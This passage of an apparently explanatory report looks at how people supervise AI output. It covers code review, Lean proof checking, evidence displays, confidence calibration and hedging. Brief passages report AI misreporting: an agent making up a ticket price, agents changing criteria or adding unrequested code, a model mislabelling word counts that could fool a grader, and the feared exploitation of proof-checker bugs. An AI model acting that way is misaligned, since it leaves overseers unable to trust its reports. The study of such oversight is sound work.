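A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when they did one trouble-free task in between. This would fit with people learning from each uneventful item to expect fewer errors. But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants who had already seen a failure did about as well on silent defects (40%) as those who hadn't (39%).

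If people mostly fail by checking the wrong thing, an interface could help by showing what the tests leave out. A line such as "no test includes a refund" would have pointed directly to the check that exposes the billing defect. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements like this, though they haven't tried it. This approach has the same weakness as a list of assumptions, because the system must identify a requirement before it can report that no test covers it.

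### How developers review agents' work

Professional developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All were experienced with agents, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. They rarely watched an agent work, and mostly gave it small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. They relied on the agent's plan and on passing tests. They also assumed that a quick look would reveal most problems and that it was reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

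One developer, who reviewed the plan and ignored the steps in between, said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" But a plan describes what the agent intended to do, so it would not reveal that the agent had failed to find a ticket price and made one up.

Trusting an agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest of these habits, because supervisors are least able to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident if they agreed. This check takes little effort, but it misses any mistake that both agents make.

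The developers reviewed some work more closely than this. One who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Both approaches make sense given how much damage an error would do in each case. Several said that when they asked an agent to fix one problem, it might change other parts of the code as well, so they had to read everything again. An interface that highlighted what had changed since the last review would spare them some of that rereading.

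A later survey suggests that the volume of code still pushes developers towards shortcuts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the 203 developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. But only 38% said they relied on automated tests, and 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. The other 80% may have no record to check if a defect turns up later.

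When a change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also describes developers looking for needless complexity, additions nobody asked for, and criteria the agent had changed while working. Tests often miss these problems, since code with an unwanted feature can pass every test. A report that listed everything the agent did beyond the request would make them easier to spot.

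One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. No ordinary set of tests is that complete, because tests try only some of the possible inputs, while a mathematical proof covers all of them.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading one line per second, without trying to understand it, would take more than two years of full-time work.

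Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for doing so:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs accept every step of the proof.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three. Only the first depended on people reading something and deciding whether it meant what it should. They could start from a formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler and Stoll had already published in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) and that specialists had examined carefully. The statement is also short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, two of the code's 175,187 files contain everything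 Alpöge claims to have proved.

Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. If Claude had filled a gap by assuming something unproved, as the browser agent did with the youth price, the assumption would have appeared in the list. Lean compiles the list from the proof itself, so nobody has to rely on the AI to disclose its assumptions.

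People still have to trust the program that does the checking. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being told to. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The community used it alongside checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

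The formal statement is therefore where a mistake is most likely to survive. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean using its standard type for natural numbers. But that type includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false.

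Lean would at least reject any proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code attached. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily assume it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

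Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Stating the Riemann hypothesis requires only definitions that were already in Lean's main mathematical library. But Axiom, an AI company, has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by AI. At the time of the Xena post, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases the theorem must list.

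### What else people can specify

Much ordinary software could have a specification like this, at least in part. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of options. The simplest are tests, which specify the right output for particular inputs. An *assertion* is a condition that the program checks each time it runs, such as "the total equals approved charges minus refunds". That check would have exposed the billing defect. More demanding specifications let a computer prove that the condition holds for every possible input.

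Someone still has to decide what the specification should say. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. Either is easy to specify, but only the user knows which is right.

People also often misjudge specifications that AI has written for them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions about what short functions should return. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If 10% of assertions were wrong, an assertion approved by one of these programmers would still have about a 7% chance of being wrong. Plain-English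 explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident but less accurate.

Experts make similar mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it only required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check found the problem by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them.

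Concrete examples may be easier to judge than general rules. A system called TiCoder generates several versions of a program, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those. For the shared-elements program, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method directs the supervisor's effort to cases where the user's intention is in doubt. It can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

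Formal checking suits work in which a computer has access to everything that determines whether the result is right, as with proofs and many programs. Most tasks meet this condition only partly. In the aquarium task, a computer could verify the arithmetic, and the family could choose between weekday and weekend prices if the agent told them the choice mattered. But no proof can establish the youth price. To check it, the family would need to see the aquarium's own price list.

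## Evidence a reader can check quickly

*Evidence* here means material that exists independently of what the AI system says, such as a web page, a contract or a table of measurements. The family can compare the price the agent used with the aquarium's price list, for example. An explanation is the AI's own argument for its answer, so it can repeat a mistake in the answer, such as a wrong price. A citation only tells the reader where to look for evidence.

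*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is asked about a deadline and says that, according to the agency's official notice, applications close on Friday. Mentioning the notice makes the answer sound well founded, but the user has nothing to inspect unless the assistant also links to it.

Someone who wants to use the notice has to do four things:

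1. Open it.
2. Find the passage about the deadline.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Judge whether the notice is genuine, current and reliable.

Designers can remove much of the work in the first two steps:

| What the interface shows | What it saves the reader | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a source | Very little | Search for the document, then all four steps |
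| Link to the page | Searching for the document | Find the passage, judge support and reliability |
| Deep link, which opens the page at the passage | Finding the passage | Judge support and reliability |
| Word-for-word quotation | Opening the page and finding the passage | Judge support and reliability without the surrounding text |
| Quotation with key words highlighted | Some of the reading as well | The same, and notice what the highlights leave out |

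A quotation saves the reader the first two steps only if the reader can trust that it is real. Language models sometimes misquote, but ordinary software can compare a quotation with the page it came from. It is harder to automate judging whether the quotation supports the claim and whether the source is reliable. If the AI makes those judgments and reports a verdict, the reader again has to take the AI's word.

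### How often people ask for evidence

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases, and otherwise carried on. Biswas and Lin don't report the overall split between asking and disputing, but when users had accepted the previous answer, they asked for support for the next one 8.2% of the time and disputed it 10.1% of the time.

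Asking for support includes questions such as "Are you sure?", which users put to the same system that made the claim, so the share of users who asked to see evidence was well below 28.7%. A few conversations account for much of the questioning. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least about 71% of answers.

These figures could be too high or too low. The study left out answers that received no reply, and users may have accepted many of these without comment. It also couldn't detect when people clicked on a source or checked the answer elsewhere. All the conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and a language model labelled them. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for asking and for disputing.

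Most of the answers gave readers little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time, so the true ratio of appeals to web addresses is probably nearer 16 to 1 than 24 to 1. Some products also show sources in panels that the saved records omit, so users may have seen more evidence than the study counted.

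Users questioned answers that included a link more often than answers without one. This could mean that links encourage scrutiny, or that assistants supply links to users who are already sceptical.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work help people judge whether a sentence is true. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that its chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained human fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

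The team then built a separate AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Software confirmed that every quotation matched the search results word for word. The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence by the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

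The AI fact-checker's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online who worked without the AI were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those 280 sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

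Could an AI that does worse than people on these sentences still help people judge them? To find out, the team assigned new groups, averaging 72 people, to ten conditions. One group had no help from the AI, though they could search the web themselves. Other groups saw the search results alone, the search results with selected quotations, or various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts. This is how often individuals were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences in three of the conditions:

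| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. For people without AI help, the paper gives 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in its appendix. Only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts. Using 69.3% would reduce the gain from evidence from 6 points to 4.

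Showing people only quotations helped when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong. This happened even though the interface warned people that the AI's summary could mislead them and that even genuine quotations might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

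Quotations may have done no harm partly because the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a reader who saw only the evidence could still reach the right one. Selecting the quotations also mattered, since people who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, hardly better than those with no help. The debate group scored 64.9%, perhaps because the debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

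The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from showing reasoning with verdicts. If quotations made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 2.3% of the time. But the team compared nine kinds of help with no help and didn't correct for making several comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a result this unlikely about 19% of the time. A standard correction would require a probability below about 0.6%. The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts meets that threshold, with a probability below 0.1%.

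In this study, every kind of help made people take longer per sentence, and search results alone took the longest. People without help were free to research each sentence but may often have relied on a quick search or what they already knew. In terms of the earlier formulas, quotations seem to have raised *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, without lowering *c*, the effort a check takes.

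The team also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus didn't reliably improve overall accuracy, and people who saw reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on them. In the maze studies, a 50-cent bonus had reduced overreliance, but anyone could show that a path was wrong by following it to a wall. Extra effort is less useful when the reader has no definite way to check the answer.

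### The combined system and practised raters

The team tested the full system by collecting several judgements per sentence from people who saw search results and quotations. The majority vote was right for 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

That would leave about 165 sentences with the wrong label. As in the hundred-claims example, most of the errors would be in items that no person looked at. The AI was confident and wrong on around 125 of those 1,638 sentences.

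The 91.3% figure may also be somewhat inflated. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result. It also let people from the earlier experiments take part again, so some had already practised.

Practice mattered a lot. In a third round of experiments with the same pool of raters, individual raters without help judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group with quotations. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with those who saw quotations, so much of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice.

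Practised raters may have learned to find for themselves what the quotations gave beginners. Better raters may also have been more likely to return. In either case, a display that helps new staff could become useless or harmful within months, and a test on beginners wouldn't show this.

### Passages, links and highlights

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that compared evidence and explanations more directly. In it, 80 people judged claims that other people had deliberately made hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw an explanation from the model then behind ChatGPT, which was correct on 78% of the claims.

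| What people saw | Time per claim | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.5 minutes | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 1 minute | 87% | 35% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), so someone comparing only the averages would have chosen explanations, which were faster. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. In those cases, people who read the passages were right 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

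One reason may be the amount of text. Ten paragraphs averaging 188 words come to nearly 1,900 words, far more than most people can read closely in two and a half minutes. The quotations in the Google DeepMind study were usually a couple of sentences long. Irons and colleagues likewise found that people caught the most errors per minute when they were given only the relevant passages.

Si and colleagues tried two ways to keep people from relying too much on explanations while still letting them check claims quickly. One group saw arguments for and against each claim, and another saw the explanation with the passages. Both groups relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate overall than people who had only the passages.

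Links take more effort to check than passages, because the reader has to click through to see the evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that links to sources reduced overreliance. They also made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did. Both sources and explanations made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. This is good if the sources resolved people's questions, but bad if people were reassured just by seeing that there were sources.

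In the same study, inconsistencies in an explanation reduced overreliance even compared with giving no explanation. But that finding is based on only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. The researchers used inconsistencies that had arisen naturally instead of adding them, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Highlights can save reading time, but they can also make readers worse at catching wrong answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark which facts in a question each part of their answer used, so the highlights pointed to the question and not to outside sources. The team asked 63 students to judge answers to maths and reading questions, with or without highlights, in at most two minutes each. Students with highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 seconds for those without. They accepted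 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but rejected only 55% of wrong answers, compared with 72%.

The scoring may explain part of that last difference, because the team counted any judgement that took more than two minutes as a rejection. Students without highlights were slower, so this rule probably raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy, because models are usually right. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, then at the rates in the study, students with highlights would accept 4.5 of the wrong answers and reject 14 of the right ones. Without highlights, they would accept 2.8 of the wrong answers and reject 19 of the right ones. Highlights would therefore reduce total mistakes from about 22 to 18.5, but they would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer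 were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

Both groups caught errors at almost exactly the same rate per minute. A supervisor with far more answers than they have time to check could therefore use highlights without catching fewer errors, but one with enough time to check every answer would do better without them.

### When sources mislead

A genuine quotation may fail to support the claim beside it. For instance, the agency's notice might say that its *office* closes on Friday but not mention applications. A reader can catch this by comparing the two sentences instead of taking the quotation marks as proof. Participants in the study by Si and colleagues often said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

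One true claim in that study was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked to argue that the claim was false, the model cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and treated Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13". The facts came from Wikipedia, but neither supported the conclusion. A display that put each half of the claim next to its own quotation would make both mistakes easy to see.

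Such mismatches are common in real products. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes an evaluation by Liu and co-authors, which found that popular AI search engines often gave answers containing unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Biswas and Lin cite a separate experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

Missing evidence is harder to detect. Suppose the notice does give Friday as the application deadline, but the agency later moved the deadline to Wednesday. The quotation is real, supports the claim, and comes from the right agency, so a reader who carefully compares the claim with the quotation will accept it, and the applicant will still miss the deadline.

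In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a passage described an American football game in which one player kicked field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the last quarter. The model highlighted the first two and answered that he had kicked two, and readers accepted the answer. The third was also on the screen, and readers could have found it by reading the whole passage, but highlights are meant to save them from having to do that.

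When the evidence comes from a web search, the screen may not show all the evidence a reader needs. Even the ten passages that Si and colleagues retrieved lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of claims. Google DeepMind trained its fact-checker to search for evidence against each claim as well as for it, which should reduce the problem. But a reader who sees no contrary quotation still can't tell whether none exists, the search missed it or the AI left it out. To find out, they have to do the searching that the quotation was meant to spare them.

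The source may also not exist. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, and the judge sanctioned them in 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Even before language models were widely used, some titles matched no known work because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the paper estimated the number of invented references from the rise above that earlier level. It estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

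By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Many papers contained a few, but very few papers had mostly invented references. A reader who checked five references in a typical paper would almost certainly find that all five were real.

Expert review also missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

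Of these failures, invented sources are the easiest for a computer to catch, because it can look up every reference before a person sees any. Zhao and colleagues' software matched 95.1% of references on its first pass. Many of the rest were real works with badly recorded titles or items that were not academic papers, so the software had to filter and search again before a missing match was useful evidence of an invented source. An interface could run a similar lookup and show the supervisor only the references that still had no match. A match would confirm only that a work with that title exists, so the supervisor would still have to judge whether the work supports the claim.

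### The hundred claims with quotations

In the example of the report with 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, a full check took 3 minutes and exposed an error 9 times in 10. Suppose that opening the source and finding the passage account for 2 of those minutes, and the interface now shows a verified quotation beside each claim. A check then takes 1 minute. Suppose also that it exposes only 80% of errors, because the reader no longer sees the rest of the page. In an hour, the supervisor catches:

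(60 / 1) × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4.8 errors

With full checks, the supervisor would catch 1.8 errors an hour. If the supervisor strikes out the errors found, about 5.5% of the remaining claims are wrong, compared with 8.4% before. The quick check would still catch 1.8 errors an hour if it exposed only 30% of the errors in the claims checked. But the 2-minute saving is an assumption, and the Google DeepMind raters, who could answer without opening any source, took longer when they had quotations.

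The 80% also hides which errors the quick check exposes. Suppose that 8 of the 10 wrong claims conflict with their quotations, and the other 2 have genuine, supportive quotations but omit later evidence that overturns them. If the quick check exposes all of the first kind and none of the second, its average is still 80%:

| Errors caught in an hour | Quotation contradicts the claim (8) | Contrary evidence omitted (2) |
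|---|---|---|
| Quick checks of 60 claims | 4.8 | 0 |
| Full checks of 20 claims | 1.44 | 0.36 |

Quick checks prevent less harm than full 3-minute checks only if an error of omission is more than about nine times as damaging as an error of the other kind. That is possible if the two claims with errors of omission concern, for example, a drug dose and a legal deadline. Another 40 minutes of quick checks would cover the whole report and catch all eight of the other errors, but the two errors of omission would remain. A supervisor who knows which claims could do that much damage should spend the full 3 minutes on each of them, including a search for contrary evidence, and check the rest against their quotations.

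## Showing where the AI may be wrong

A supervisor can usually tell from a claim's subject, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline, how much damage an error would do, but it is harder to tell from reading the claim whether it is likely to be wrong. The AI system may have some information about this, such as how strongly it favoured its answer over the alternatives. An interface that displays this information lets the supervisor check the most doubtful claims first. The benefit depends on whether the system is less confident when it is wrong, and on whether supervisors act on what the interface shows.

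### Calibration and discrimination

A system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. It has good *discrimination* if it gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. A system can have either without the other.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a standard measure of each. *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

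calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three AI systems each produce a report with 100 claims, 10 of them wrong. As before, the supervisor has an hour, and each 3-minute check exposes an error 9 times in 10. The supervisor starts with the claims that have the lowest confidence:

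| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUC | Errors caught in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | Yes | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 65% for 20 claims (7 wrong), 96% for the other 80 (3 wrong) | Yes | 0.78 | 6.3 |
| 98% for the 10 wrong claims, 99% for the 90 right ones | No | 1 | 9 |

The system that assigns 90% confidence to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its supervisor might as well choose which claims to check at random. The system that singles out 20 claims has in effect flagged them, and 35% of those are wrong, so in an hour the supervisor catches (60 / 3) × 0.35 × 0.9 = 6.3 errors. If the supervisor removes these errors, 3.9% of the remaining claims are wrong, compared with 8.4% after an hour of random checks.

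Calibration matters when the supervisor has to decide where to stop checking. In the earlier example, where a wrong claim took an hour to fix later, a 3-minute check was worthwhile only if the claim had at least a 5.6% chance of being wrong. The flagged claims are far above that threshold and the other 80, at 3.75%, are below it, so the supervisor can sensibly stop after the flagged ones. The overconfident system ranks its claims perfectly but gives none of them more than a 2% chance of error, so a supervisor who took its figures literally would check nothing and miss all ten errors.

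### What readers can tell from an answer

Most chatbots give an answer without a confidence figure, so readers have to judge the system's confidence from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people saw questions with answers and explanations from one of three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini) and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The team compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which it calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

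The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 or 0.60 for the readers' estimates. In the hundred-claims example, flagging 20 claims would catch six or seven of the ten errors at the models' AUC, but fewer than four at the readers'. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their answers did not convey. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

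These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because the team chose questions to cover every level of confidence. In ordinary use, a model may be highly confident about nearly everything, which makes its errors harder to pick out. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the team varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

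The team then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, as if the model had said "I am not sure" whenever its confidence was low. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects, and the group as a whole gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the AI 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help a supervisor who cannot check it.

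### Numbers and hedges

A percentage is the most precise way to display confidence, but people often find percentages hard to interpret or act on. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed programmers a design that gave a single confidence score for a whole block of AI-written code. One programmer said that 80% and 90% felt much the same, and another said that anything below 100% would still need debugging. Even if the score for a whole report or program is well calibrated, the supervisor still has to find the error. Adding a number can also fail when the display is already persuasive. In the Google DeepMind study, raters did worse with a display that included reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

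*Hedges*, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", need no extra space on the screen and are familiar from conversation. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested them with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four, and they could also follow its links or search the web. The AI never hedged for some of these participants, while for the rest it hedged on half the questions, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

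People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% compared with 63.9%. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance, possibly because people more often took them to mean that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting, and less often that the AI was limited.

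The experimenters assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. This is how often people answered correctly:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, other answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
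| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| General group, other answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |

First-person hedges on right answers did little harm, probably because participants could look things up. They reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the others in the same group. An unnecessary hedge takes up a supervisor's time, but it need not lead to a wrong decision if a check can show that the answer is right. Steyvers's participants could not check answers, and their accuracy did not improve.

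On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it did much better than people who saw its hedged answers. They also did slightly better overall (74.2%). The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate in a real product, so this comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

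The exact wording matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet reliance differed by 32 percentage points between them. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so chance may explain part of the gap. The strongest and weakest phrases are clear enough, but a model that freely used the ones in the middle would convey its confidence inconsistently. A designer could limit the model to two or three phrases and test how people respond to each.

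### Marks on particular words

Marking doubtful words or lines shows the supervisor where to look, which a score for the whole output cannot do. The simplest way to choose what to mark is to use the model's *generation probabilities*. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time and calculates a probability for each, so an interface can highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

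Vasconcelos and colleagues compared marking improbable tokens with marking the code that programmers were most likely to change. To identify that code, they first had nine programmers correct AI-written solutions to short Python problems. They then marked every token that at least four of the six people working on a problem had edited. In the main study, 30 other programmers each corrected three of these solutions, one with no marks, one with improbable tokens marked and one with likely edits marked. The two kinds of marks covered almost the same amount of text.

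| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Reached the 10-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable tokens. It was less certain that they were faster than with no marks, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Marking improbable tokens had no measurable benefit, and one programmer said of those marks, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

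Generation probabilities fail to show where code is wrong because a token can be improbable and still correct. When a model names a new variable, dozens of names may be suitable, so each has a low probability. In one solution, the probability marks fell on the correct word that begins a function, where the model had several good options. They missed a keyword that doesn't exist in Python because the model had given it a high probability.

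Marks on likely edits worked better because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. This result shows how useful good marks can be, but not that a system can produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest using records of programmers' everyday edits to learn where marks belong. Even with these marks, some participants did not know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line. A short reason beside the mark, such as "this adds an extra zero to every result", would tell them what to check.

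### Asking a model to report its shortcuts

Besides its confidence in an answer, an agent may be able to report how it did the work, such as that it guessed the aquarium's youth ticket price. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report such shortcuts. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, a separate report that lists the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting a violation.

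In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the first sentence marked "(12)" has only 11 words. The labels could mislead a grader or a hurried reader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, in which case the share of *violations* that went unreported was higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. The 4.4% figure also leaves out false confessions, which would take up a supervisor's effort.

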